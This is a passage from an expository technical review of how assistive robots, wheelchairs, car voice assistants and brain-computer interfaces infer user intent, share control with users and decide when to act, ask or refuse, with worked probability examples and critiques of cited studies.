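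An engineer told Huang that voice assistants can fail in the rain because noise from the rain, wind, road and engine drowns out the user's voice, the microphone in the roof may get damp, and the network connection may become unstable. The engineer also mentioned possible faults in the car's electrical or control systems, which would stop the roof from closing even if the software interpreted the request correctly. These general explanations didn't come from an inspection, so they don't establish which step failed in this car.

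Engineers at several carmakers described slow or absent responses in heavy rain as a common problem. Heavy rain is also when someone most needs the roof to close. The driver could reach a manual control, but a passenger with paralysis might not be able to.

### Using the scene, gestures and habits

A person interprets "bring me that" by looking around, checking where the speaker is pointing and remembering what the speaker usually wants. Designers now try to give robots the same information, often by combining cameras with a large language model or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

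Rana and colleagues convert a camera image into a scene graph, a list of objects with their properties and their relations to one another. The language model then looks up the parts it needs. In one example, the user asks for the block inside the red bowl. The model finds two red bowls, then looks up their contents and finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other. It then prompts the user to specify which block they meant.

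The researchers ran 400 simulated trials, divided equally among clear requests, vague requests, missing objects and duplicate objects. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system recognised 99% of vague requests and 96% of missing objects, but only 77% of duplicates. The robot has nothing to pick up when an object is missing, but if two red blocks both fit the request, the model may simply choose one. The system completed 51% of the duplicate trials correctly, compared with 62% for an older method called Inner Monologue.

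The model recognised duplicates much better when it looked things up one step at a time. When it received the whole scene graph at once, it recognised only 32% of them. Giving a model more information about a room therefore doesn't guarantee that it will notice an ambiguity. All of these trials were simulated, so they didn't include the perception errors of a real camera or the execution errors of a real arm.

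Gestures can help when several objects match the words. Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, studied requests made from outside the robot's view. Their system, MIEL, uses a set of microphones to find the direction of the voice, so that the robot can turn and see where the speaker is pointing. It then estimates a probability for each object on a stored map in three ways:

- how well the object's label and picture match the words of the request
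- whether the object is in the area that the word for "that" implies, since Japanese has separate sets of words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both
- how closely the object lines up with the direction from the speaker's eyes through their wrist

The system multiplies the three to get a combined score for each object, much like the Bayesian updates used for joystick input. It then sends the five most likely objects, with pictures, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which either chooses one or generates a single question for the user. If the answer doesn't make clear which object the user means, the system picks the most probable one.

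The researchers tested 90 requests in a mock home whose map contained 114 objects. MIEL chose the right object 63% of the time for detailed requests such as "bring me that stuffed pig", 60% for "bring me that doll" and 37% for "bring me that". Overall it was right 53% of the time, compared with 98% for a person who stood in the robot's place and could ask a question.

Questions accounted for much of MIEL's success. Without them, it was right 36% of the time overall and 13% of the time for "bring me that". But GPT-4o repeatedly generated questions about what the object was used for, which doesn't help much when there are several cups. The person could also follow the speaker's gaze, which MIEL did not use.

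Toyota's Human Support Robot mapped the room but didn't carry out the requests. The researchers recorded the speaker's voice and posture in advance and assumed the robot would turn to face the speaker whenever it located the voice to within 29 degrees. They then checked which object the software selected, and it was the wrong one in 42 of the 90 cases. The software could also fail if someone had moved an object since the mapping, and it could never select an object missing from the map, just as a joystick system can't select a goal that isn't on its list.

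In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) try to infer from a person's habits which parts of a chore they want help with, since neither a camera image nor a pointing finger reveals this. Their software watches a user and rates how much each task demands of them on 15 criteria, such as overhead reaching, bending and strength. It compares the tasks the user does themselves with those they ask the robot to do, and trains a simple statistical model to predict which new tasks they would want to hand over. The user doesn't have to demonstrate or explain anything.

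When the user makes a vague request, a vision-language model (GPT-5.4 in these tests) proposes up to ten tasks and scores how relevant each is to the situation. The software multiplies this relevance by the predicted preference for help. In an invented example, pressing the washer's start button has a relevance of 0.8 and a preference score of 0.3, while picking up a sock has 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.24 and 0.54, so the robot would offer to pick up the sock. The user can accept or decline.

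Aliasghari and Nejat tested the home version on videos of three scenarios, each ending with the user asking for help with the laundry. The user had previously asked for help with high shelves in the first scenario, bending in the second and heavy lifting in the third. They ran each scenario ten times. With the model set to reason for longer, at least one of the top two suggestions both fitted the user's habits and helped to start the washer in 9, 10 and 10 runs, respectively. With less reasoning, this happened in 8, 10 and 7 runs.

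When the researchers removed the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions matched the user's habits in seven of the ten high-shelf runs and six of the ten heavy-lifting runs. When the system ignored the user's recent activity, some suggestions matched the user's habits but did not help start the washer.

These results show that the software can detect a pattern the researchers had built into the videos. Real habits are less regular, and someone who usually wants help with bending may sometimes want something else. The researchers plan user studies to compare the suggestions with what people intended. They also note that the software observes the user only at intervals, so it can miss a quick action, such as pressing a button, and then offer to do a job the user has already done.

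No robot moved in the laundry tests, but the team used a physical robot in two staged scenes at a university reception desk, where researchers played the receptionist, students and instructor. The receptionist asked for an announcement without naming a classroom, and the robot chose one that matched the kind of help the receptionist had requested before. The scenes show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often the robot would choose correctly.

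Generating the laundry suggestions took about 56 to 76 seconds on average with more reasoning and 20 to 24 seconds with less. Someone might tolerate that delay for a household chore, but not for headlights or a moving wheelchair. Because the user picks from the suggestions, a bad guess wastes time but doesn't set off an unwanted movement.

### Detecting ambiguity in surgical instructions

Software can also check for ambiguity before trying to resolve it. Davila and colleagues designed a system for surgeons who give spoken instructions to a robotic assistant. A language model scores each instruction five times on a scale from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous), with a different prompt each time. One prompt has the model analyze the instruction step by step. The other four focus on wording, surgical context, missing procedural details, and misunderstandings that could endanger the patient.

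The system then compares these scores with those of 40 example instructions that the researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear. For each label, it calculates how unusual the new instruction would be:

unusualness = |mean score − average for that label| + 0.5 × variance of the five scores.

Suppose the ambiguous examples average 7 and the clear ones average 2. For a new instruction with a mean score of 6.5 and a variance of 1, the software adds the distance from each average to 0.5 for the variance. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the ambiguous label and 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 for the clear one. The software then calculates the proportion of examples with each label that are at least that unusual, with a small correction for sample size, and rejects the label if the proportion is 10% or less. If it rejects both labels or neither, it classifies the instruction as uncertain, which could also prompt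 a request for clarification.

The test used 40 written instructions, half of them ambiguous. With Google's Gemma 3 12B model, the system correctly identified 17 of the 20 ambiguous instructions and 16 of the 20 clear ones, an accuracy of 82.5%. With Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, it correctly identified 16 of the ambiguous instructions and 12 of the clear ones, an accuracy of 70%. Each model caught only three of the five instructions whose ambiguity could endanger a patient. Five examples are too few to estimate a rate, but missing two is worrying. The study involved no robot, no speech and no view of the operation, so the software couldn't use the surroundings to interpret a word like "it".

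The even split between clear and ambiguous instructions also makes the alerts look more useful than they might be in an operating theatre. If only 5 of every 100 instructions were ambiguous, a system with Gemma's rates would flag about 4 of those 5, along with 19 of the 95 clear ones. More than four in five alerts would interrupt the surgeon unnecessarily.

### When software repairs the words

A person whose speech is slurred may get a garbled transcript from an ordinary speech recogniser. Others cannot speak at all and use a brain-computer interface that turns their attempts to speak or type into text, often with many errors. In both cases, a language model can repair the text by favouring words that commonly occur together. In symbols,

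P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words).

The first term on the right comes from the speech recogniser or brain decoder and measures how well the words fit the signal. The second term comes from the language model and measures how common the words are. It is the prior, like the starting probabilities given to the cup and the tissues.

A person in an adjustable bed might say "lower the head", meaning the section behind their shoulders. Suppose the software compares only this and "lower the bed". The signal fits "head" slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.6 against 0.4, but the language model gives "lower the bed" a probability of 0.8 and "lower the head" 0.2. Multiplying these gives 0.12 for "head" and 0.32 for "bed", so the software chooses "lower the bed", which has a probability of about 0.73. This is a fluent command that the bed can carry out, but it isn't what the person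 asked for.

*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* likens these language models to autocorrect, since they can pull a person's message towards common phrases. It argues for judging this risk against how well decoders currently work. Language models can greatly reduce decoding errors. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that Brain2Qwerty v2, which decodes text from brain signals recorded without surgery, got 39% of words wrong with a language model and 55% without one.

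However, the language model also increased the number of wrong characters, probably in part because it sometimes replaces a misspelt word with a completely different one. A reader can often guess that "lowr the hesd" means "lower the head", but would have no reason to suspect an error if they saw only "lower the bed".

Wrong corrections matter more when the text controls a device. If a user types "lowr the hesd" to lower the head of a bed and the software can't match it to a command, the bed stays still and the user has to try again. If a language model changes the text to "lower the bed", the bed makes the wrong movement. Device commands are also often short, so the model has few surrounding words to help it choose correctly.

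An August 2026 preprint by Gorenshtein and colleagues, as summarised in Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026), measured how often language models change the meaning of text when repairing it. The researchers gave 20 models text with simulated typing errors. For phrases like those that people with ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, store for later use, the models changed the meaning of 2.2% of messages when the text had no errors and 60.3% when 40% of the characters were wrong. Once 20% to 30% of the characters were wrong, harmful changes outnumbered useful repairs.

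The models' confidence was a poor predictor of these mistakes. Among repairs that a model rated at least 90% certain, 28.4% didn't match the original message. Restricting the models to cautious edits or letting them decline to answer helped, but the best policy still changed the meaning of 18 in every 100 messages. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds a similar weakness in systems that decode brain activity, whose confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

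Despite the summary's title, the preprint's experiment used no brain signals, and no device acted on the text. Random typing errors may be easier or harder to repair than a real decoder's errors, and some changes in meaning might not have changed what a device did. The 60.3% figure therefore does not estimate how often a bed or wheelchair would move wrongly.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used an implanted system to communicate almost daily. Its language model chose the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and each word appeared on a screen, where he could correct mistakes. A listener can wait for him to make these corrections, but a device that acts as soon as the sentence is complete would not give him time.

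Designers could restrict the language model to a list of commands the device accepts. This would remove strange sentences, but it wouldn't prevent the mistake with the bed, because "lower the head" and "lower the bed" would both be on the list. The list would also need a "no command" entry, which the brain-controlled wheelchair lacked. Without one, the software would turn a remark to a visitor into a command.

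## Dividing control between the user and the machine

Users usually keep steering after the software starts to help, so the device needs a rule for combining two commands. The simplest rule is linear blending:

device's command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × machine's command.

Here a is the machine's share of control. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the user's steering has no effect. According to *SAPS* (2026), Dragan and Srinivasa formalised this approach under the name policy blending. Blending remains common. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from three robotics venues between 2020 and 2024 in *Shared Control/Autonomy* and found that 32 blended inputs. Only optimisation methods were more common, with 41.

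Suppose a robot arm's software has identified a cup on the left as the target, but the user wants a phone on the right. Count leftward motion as positive, with 1 as full speed. The machine's command is +1, and the user pushes the stick fully to the right, which gives −1. With a = 0.8, the arm receives 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so it still moves towards the cup at 60% of full speed. If the user releases the stick, the arm speeds up to 80%.

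In this case, the arm's speed is 2a − 1, so the user can stop it only if a is 0.5 or less and reverse it only if a is below 0.5.

That limit is lower for people with weak signals, who are also the people who most need the machine's help. If the user's strongest command is U and the machine's command is M, the user can halt the arm only if the machine's share a ≤ U / (U + M). A person who can push the stick only 40% of the way has a U of 0.4, so they can't halt an arm that the machine is driving at full speed (M = 1) once the machine's share passes about 0.29.

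If the machine can move the arm at no more than a quarter of the user's top speed, the user can still stop the arm when the machine has an 80% share of control. An 80% cap alone, like the one in the VOSA experiments, doesn't guarantee that a user can overpower a wrong guess. The machine's command also has to be slower than the user's, or its share has to drop when the user resists.

Blending the user's and machine's commands can go wrong even when both are good. For example, a user might steer a wheelchair 30° to the left to avoid a pillar while the machine steers 30° to the right. Either course would clear the pillar, but with equal weights the sideways parts cancel, and the chair drives straight at it at 87% of its speed. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) call this the disagreement dilemma and credit Trautman, who described it in 2015.

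Giving the user and the machine unequal weights does not help much. If the pillar is 1 metre wide and 2 metres ahead, and the chair is 60 centimetres wide, the middle of the chair must pass at least 80 centimetres to one side of the pillar's centre. A 30° course would take it about 1.15 metres to the side by then, but blending reduces this to 1.15 × |2a − 1| metres, where a is the machine's share of control. If the user and the machine both hold their course, the chair hits the pillar at any machine share between about 0.15 and 0.85. Averaging makes sense only when the two inputs are estimates of the same path.

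### Raising the machine's share with its confidence

If the machine's share of control is fixed, a poor guess about the user's goal gets as much weight as a good one. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), Dragan and Srinivasa instead based the share on the machine's confidence, which in their proposal increases as the robot approaches the inferred goal. Other designers measure confidence by comparing the probabilities of the candidate goals. Song and colleagues consider confidence-based shares generally better than shares that are constant or based only on distance.

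When confidence is low, a wrong guess does little harm because the user has most of the control. The danger is a confident wrong guess, which a rule based on distance can create. Suppose the machine's share of control rises steadily from 0, when the hand is 60 centimetres from the cup, to 1 at the cup. If a user who wants the phone pushes back fully before the halfway point, the hand retreats, and it speeds up as the machine's share falls. If the same user reacts just after the halfway point, the hand keeps advancing and their resistance has less and less effect. A slow reaction could therefore determine which object the arm reaches.

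Setting the machine's share of control by the goal's probability reduces this problem, since each push away from the cup is evidence that the user doesn't want it. But a listed goal can still look near-certain when the user wants something that isn't on the list, so Zurek and colleagues base the machine's share on how well the goal explains the user's input.

*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes two further protections in a system that lets people move a robot arm with brain signals. The user's share of control never falls below a minimum, which the designers adapt to that person's needs and abilities. The system also raises this share above a safety threshold when the user's command differs greatly from the machine's, so that the user can move away from the machine's command.

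Guaranteeing the user at least 30% of the control might not achieve much alone. The machine's share can still reach 70%, and a wrong guess would then move the arm at 40% speed against the user's full push. The user needs the break-away rule to override the machine.

### Planning for several goals at once

All of these rules pick one goal and then decide how hard to pursue it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat the goal as unknown and look for the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the candidates. For each possible movement m, the software calculates

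expected cost of m = Σ_g P(g) × C(m, g),

where P(g) is the probability of goal g, and C(m, g) is the cost of making that movement and then finishing by the best route to g.

A complete solution would also plan for everything the robot might learn from the user's later input, but this takes too much computation. Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, in which the robot acts as if the user's goal will become known right after the next step. One drawback is that the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

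Suppose the cup and the tissues both stand 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, with the cup 15 centimetres to the left and the tissues 15 centimetres to the right. The arm can move 10 centimetres straight ahead or 10 centimetres directly towards the cup:

| Movement | Distance left to cup | Distance left to tissues | Expected distance if P(cup) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm | 33.5 cm |
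| Towards the cup | 32.7 cm | 35.8 cm | 33.9 cm |

The arm moves straight ahead, which helps with either goal. Turning towards the cup becomes the better move only when the probability that the cup is the goal passes about 0.73. A wrong leading guess therefore does little harm at the start, when the software has the least information.

If the two objects were on opposite sides of the hand, moving towards one would move it away from the other, and the software could offer little help until the user's input favoured one of them. The method also can't plan for an object missing from its list.

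In a user study by Javdani and colleagues, people finished tasks faster and with less input when the robot planned over several possible goals than when it used a standard method that predicts one goal and then blends the user's input with the robot's. But participants had mixed opinions and described a tradeoff between finishing quickly and keeping control. The longer *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) reports faster completion and less joystick input than with Dragan and Srinivasa's method. When the robot held a fork, methods that waited for a confident prediction helped to position it only at the end of the movement, while planning over several goals let the help begin sooner.

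### Returning control when the two disagree

Another approach is to set a disagreement threshold. The machine helps while its command is similar to the user's, and returns control when the two differ by more than the threshold. If the machine guesses the user's intent wrong, the user can overrule it with one firm push in another direction.

The difficulty is that a strong disagreement may come from a spasm or a decoding error. Suppose the user's input points directly against the machine's command at full strength:

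| Rule | Guess wrong, user correcting it | Guess right, input is a spasm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's share fixed at 0.8 | Wrong way at 60% speed | Right way at 60% speed |
| Machine's share fixed at 0.5 | Stops | Stops |
| Control returned to the user | Right way at full speed | Wrong way at full speed |

Returning control to the user is the best of these rules when the user is correcting the machine and the worst when the user is having a spasm. Which case matters more depends on how often each happens and what the arm is holding.

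Song and colleagues criticise earlier systems that used such thresholds, including one of their own, because a command that exceeds the threshold may still not be what the user intended. They also say designers have no theoretical justification for where they set the threshold. Hagenow and colleagues note that raw input from muscle or brain signals is typically not good enough to complete the task. A user with very noisy signals may therefore get control back and still be unable to reach the phone.

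Robot Trajectron V2, the navigation system that Song and colleagues propose, replaces the threshold with Bayes' rule:

P(intent | command, surroundings) ∝ P(command | intent) × P(intent | surroundings).

The first term on the right describes how noisy the interface is, so a large disagreement counts for more when it comes from a precise joystick than from an unreliable brain signal. The last term is a prior that a neural network learns from how people have steered before.

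The prior can also contain several separate paths, which lets the method steer around the pillar. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to paths 30° left and 30° right, with a standard deviation of 5° around each. The user commands 20° left through an interface with a standard deviation of 15°. That command is about 120 times as likely if they intend to go left as if they intend to go right. The software therefore chooses a heading of about 29° left, which clears the pillar. A linear blend would not clear it if the machine had already chosen the right-hand path.

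This prior could still override an unusual wish, as the laser scan did in the brain-controlled wheelchair. Someone who wants to stop in front of the pillar to read a notice may have to work against a model trained only on examples of people driving past.

Song and colleagues tested the system with people using a keyboard and with monkeys using brain implants. They report that it estimated intent better than existing methods and struck a good balance between safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. A keyboard gives much cleaner input than a puff of breath, so trials with disabled users are still needed.

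### Shares that depend on the moment

Newer systems often change the machine's share of control from moment to moment. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a system trained to give the user more control at decision points, such as when the robot's hand could turn towards either of two objects and a wrong guess by the software would send it to the wrong one. The software identifies these points when its predictions of the best direction have more than one peak. Between decision points, the robot has more control. The system outperformed direct control in tests, but the users were simulated.

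*SAPS* applies blending to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It compares three rules: letting the operator take over completely, sharing control equally, and setting the share by how closely the operator's and the model's commands agree in direction. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

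A rule based on agreement works well when the user steers directly against the machine. Suppose the machine's share of control is a = 1 / (1 + e^(−3c)), where c is the cosine similarity between the two commands. When the commands are opposed, a drops to 0.05 and the device moves the user's way at 90% speed. But the rule fails at the pillar, because it treats two incompatible routes as fairly good agreement. The two courses there are 60° apart, so c is 0.5 and the machine's share is 0.82. The chair passes 73 centimetres from the pillar's centre when it needs 80, and clips the edge.

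*BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the human more control when their command diverges from the robot's, when they push harder, and when the current scene looks unlike the robot's training data. The last signal is useful because it can expose a bad guess before anyone objects. But the system is for people who correct a robot to train it, using a controller that can specify all six dimensions of hand movement. For disabled users, the strength of a push can be misleading, because a spasm may be strong and a deliberate correction from a weak muscle may be faint.

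BlenDAgger also smooths changes in the machine's share of control so that the person can adjust to having more or less control, but this delays the return of control to them. If the machine's share could fall by only 0.1 every tenth of a second, it would take 0.3 seconds to drop from 0.8 to 0.5, the level at which a full push stops the arm.

Designers can also divide control by dimension, with the user and the machine commanding different parts of the movement. In one system that Hagenow and colleagues describe, the user controls four degrees of freedom while the robot infers the remaining rotation of the hand for a grasp. A wrong guess could turn the hand to a bad angle but couldn't move it to another object. Other researchers have tried a separate blending weight for each dimension, or shifted control back to the user as the robot's camera measurements got worse.

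Only three of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed used large language models, all in 2024, and mostly to specify a task or infer intent from language. The evidence from users is also limited. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, and the median was ten among studies with more than two.

### An AI copilot for an EEG interface

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and their colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, describe an AI "copilot" they built to help people control a computer cursor or a robot arm through EEG. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), surgically implanted interfaces have so far stayed in small pilot trials, and wearable ones read brain signals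 less reliably. The team wanted the AI to compensate for some of that lower reliability.

Four people completed the study, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. Each had five sessions in early 2024. They wore electrode caps and steered by making or attempting movements; the paralysed participant attempted to move his legs.

The decoder first used a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise patterns, to extract features from the EEG. A Kalman filter then turned those features into a smooth velocity by combining each new noisy measurement with a running estimate. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the decoder kept adapting as people used it.

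Eye movements also show up in EEG, so a decoder might learn to follow the user's gaze instead of the intended movement. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on a task where the prompt's position was unrelated to the action. For example, the words "Left Leg" might appear at the upper right, and trying to move the left leg would still move the cursor towards them. After training, the researchers could not reliably recover the target's position from the network's internal activity, which is good evidence that participants were steering with motor signals rather than eye movements.

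In the cursor task, a target appeared in one of eight directions, about 8 centimetres from the centre of the screen. The participant had 24 seconds to reach it and hold the cursor there for half a second. The copilot was a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, which the team trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). UCLA Samueli says it infers intent from the decoded movements, not the person's gaze. With its help, the healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate on average, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times his. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gives a gain of up to 4.3 times.

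For the arm, the copilot had a colour camera on a tripod with a view of the table. An object detector took about 0.4 seconds to search each image for a "small cube" and a "cross". The table held four blocks and four crosses, with 12 to 14 centimetres between neighbours. The software set the height of the hand and picked up or put down a block whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of an object it could act on. The user therefore had to guide the hand across the table but didn't have to lower it, close the gripper or choose when to grasp.

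In the simpler arm task, participants moved one block to one cross. A trial ended when they put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. They succeeded as follows:

| Participant | Unaided | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

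In the harder task, participants had to move all four blocks to set places in a set order. The paralysed participant could not do this unaided, but with the copilot he took about six and a half minutes. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives his success rate as 93%.

The 93% figure needs some care, since he failed 22 of the 32 single-block trials with the same kind of help. The longer task let people correct mistakes, for example by moving a block from the wrong cross to the right one. He did the task seven times, and no number of complete successes out of seven gives 93%. The figure probably measures how many individual blocks ended up in the right place, including any that first went to the wrong one, since 26 of 28 blocks would match it.

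### Separating the user's control from the copilot's

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, Eduardo Fernández, director of a bioengineering institute at Miguel Hernández University in Spain, called the work a preliminary proof of concept. He noted that it involved a single patient, had no control group, and used tasks that did not simulate daily life.

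The researchers also selected participants whose signals they could decode. They tested two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. A third dropped out for personal reasons after learning to control the cursor. The team did not try different movements with the first two, which might have worked. Still, only one of the four people with spinal injuries who began the study appears in its results. He was paralysed only from the waist down, so he could presumably use a joystick, unlike many people who might need such a system.

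The cursor task provides little evidence about the effects of wrong guesses. It showed one target at a time, so a copilot that steered the wrong way slowed the user down but could not select anything else. A trial failed only if time ran out. With several real buttons on the screen, the same error might have led to a click on the wrong one.

The arm could choose the wrong object. In the four-block task, the researchers counted how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn what the participant did into the correct sequence. Picking up the wrong block counts as one replacement, but missing and repeated actions also add to the score, and the total doesn't show whether the person, the decoder or the copilot was at fault. The success counts for single blocks have a similar limitation, because they don't distinguish blocks on the wrong cross from trials that ran out of time.

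The automatic grasp could cause false activations, since a hand that drifted within 2.54 centimetres of the wrong block would pick it up. In four of the paralysed participant's seven attempts at the longer task, the team used a stricter rule, which also required the block or cross to be the best match for the direction of his movement. Under this rule, the arm twice failed to put a block down after reaching a cross, and once skipped the correct block and picked up a wrong one. These three events are too few to show which rule is safer, but they show that a stricter rule can cause missed commands and still allow wrong actions.

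Fernández said that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. That seems to overstate the user's control of the arm, because the software decided when to grasp and release. However, the participant probably did choose where the blocks went. If each single-block trial called for one particular block and one particular cross, random selection of both would be right once in 16 attempts, or about twice in 32, whereas he succeeded ten times. The comparison is rough because a wandering arm might reach some blocks more often than others.

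A better test keeps the copilot and the scene the same but replaces the user's signal with one recorded for a different goal. If the arm still reaches the original object, the copilot is choosing the object. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this test with brain recordings from monkeys and a simulated arm. Three coloured cubes lay in three of seven possible directions. The researchers trained the arm on each layout with each cube as the target, so the scene alone gave only a one-in-three chance of picking the right cube. Swapping in a recording for another cube redirected the arm, which shows that the brain signal determined the choice.

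Li and colleagues recorded grasps of the wrong cube separately from failures to grasp anything. Their system lifted the intended cube in 81% of 132 test scenes when it received a detailed summary of the brain activity, and in 69% when it received only the decoded direction.

This design gives the machine almost all the control. The system reads the brain signal once at the start, and the robot then completes the grasp using its cameras and joint positions. Noise in the signal can't disturb the arm during the movement, but if the first reading is wrong, the error lasts for the whole movement. The signals were stored recordings, so no user was present to notice the arm heading for the wrong cube and try to stop it.

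## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

A system that reads the user's signal once and then completes the whole grasp, like the one Li and colleagues built, can best avoid a wrong movement before the grasp starts. At that point it can act on its best guess, ask the user a clarifying question, or refuse. A single confidence threshold is a poor way to choose because some mistakes are far more serious than others.

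Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the choice from these costs. CATWAY is a gate, a layer of software that checks each instruction before a robot run by a language model carries it out. It distinguishes four kinds of instruction. A clear instruction is feasible and permitted, and has one reasonable reading, while an ambiguous one has several. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it. Derner assigns a loss to each combination of instruction and response:

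| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The losses have no unit, so only their relative sizes matter. Executing an unsafe instruction is 20 times as bad as asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction still has a loss of 2, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out.

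The gate can't be certain which kind of instruction it has received, so it multiplies each loss by the probability of that kind and chooses the response with the lowest total. The expected losses are:

- execute: 5 p(ambiguous) + 3 p(infeasible) + 20 p(unsafe)
- ask: p(clear) + p(infeasible) + 2 p(unsafe)
- refuse: 4 p(clear) + 3 p(ambiguous)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that executing beats asking only when

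p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe).

Whenever this condition holds, executing is also better than refusing. The weight of 18 is the loss of 20 from executing an unsafe instruction minus the loss of 2 from asking about it. Refusing is best when 4 p(infeasible) + 5 p(unsafe) > 3, which follows from a similar comparison.

If the only doubt is whether an instruction is safe, the robot acts when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. It refuses when the probability that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 60%, and otherwise asks. If the only doubt is which of several things the user meant, a probability above 5/6, or about 83%, is enough for the robot to act, and refusing is never the best response.

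Suppose someone asks a robot arm to bring them a mug of tea. There may be a second mug in view, and the tea may be too hot to carry safely. The table compares two sets of probabilities, then repeats the second with every loss from asking doubled:

| Clear, ambiguous, infeasible, unsafe | Execute | Ask | Refuse | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0, 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.84 | Execute |
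| 0.89, 0.08, 0, 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3.80 | Ask |
| The same, with asking twice as costly | 1.00 | 1.90 | 3.80 | Execute |

Moving one percentage point of probability from "clear" to "unsafe" is enough to make the robot ask. Doubling the penalty for asking makes it act again, although the tea is just as likely to be too hot.

### When questions are hard to answer

The losses from asking might well be twice as large for a person who answers through a single switch, waiting for a highlight to reach the right option on a screen. If the only doubt is whether the action is safe, doubling these losses raises the risk the robot will accept without asking from 1 in 19 to 1 in 9. The rule correctly counts the user's effort, but it also means that the robot acts without confirmation most often for the people who find questions hardest to answer, and some of them are also the least able to push the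 arm away.

Derner's matrix may understate the problem, because it assigns no loss to a question about an ambiguous instruction. A person using a switch has to make the same effort to answer whether or not the question was justified. If that question also had a loss of 1, the loss from asking in the second case would rise from 0.95 to 1.03, and the robot would act without any doubling.

Designers can make questions easier to answer, for example by offering a guess that the user can accept with one press. They can also make the action safer. If a lid on the mug and a slower arm cut the loss from an unsafe execution from 20 to 5, the expected loss from acting in the second case would fall from 1.00 to 0.55, though the robot would still act without asking.

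### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking when the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the interruption. Decision theorists call the benefit of asking "the value of information", an idea that Derner traces to Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to software in which either the user or the machine can take the next step. It weighed expected benefits against expected drawbacks to set thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing.

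In the simplest case, the software's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong action costs L, a question costs q, and the answer always settles the matter. Asking is then worthwhile when

q < (1 − p) × L.

In the example of the cup and the tissues, three leftward pulses on the joystick put the cup's probability at 0.77. If a wrong grasp has a loss of 5 and a question has a loss of 1, acting has an expected loss of 0.23 × 5 = 1.15, so the arm should ask. A fourth pulse would raise the cup's probability to about 0.84 and lower the expected loss of acting to 0.82, so the arm should act. If another pulse takes less effort than answering a question, waiting for it may be better.

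The same formula can check thresholds that designers chose by other means. Gopinath and Argall's arm began to give full assistance at a probability of 0.28. At that probability, acting is better than asking only if a wrong movement is less than about 1.4 times (1/0.72) as bad as a question. That could be true while the arm is moving its empty hand across a table and the user can still steer it back, but it seems unlikely when the arm is pouring.

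Answers can also be wrong, especially when the user gives them through the same unreliable signal as the original command. If the software misreads a fraction r of the answers and always follows them, asking is worthwhile only when

q < (1 − p − r) × L.

Suppose the software is 80% sure what the user wants, a wrong action does 10 units of harm, and the nuisance of a question counts as 1 unit. Acting without asking then does 2 units of harm on average, while asking does 1 if the software always reads the answer correctly. If it misreads 12% of answers, asking does 1 + 0.12 × 10 = 2.2 units, which is worse than acting. Better software would combine the answer with its earlier estimate instead of just obeying the answer, but the benefit of asking would still shrink as answers became less reliable. A separate, reliable yes/no switch may therefore help more than a more accurate guess.

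A question is also pointless if every answer leads to an equally good result. Derner's test set omits kitchen requests where the choice is between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one.

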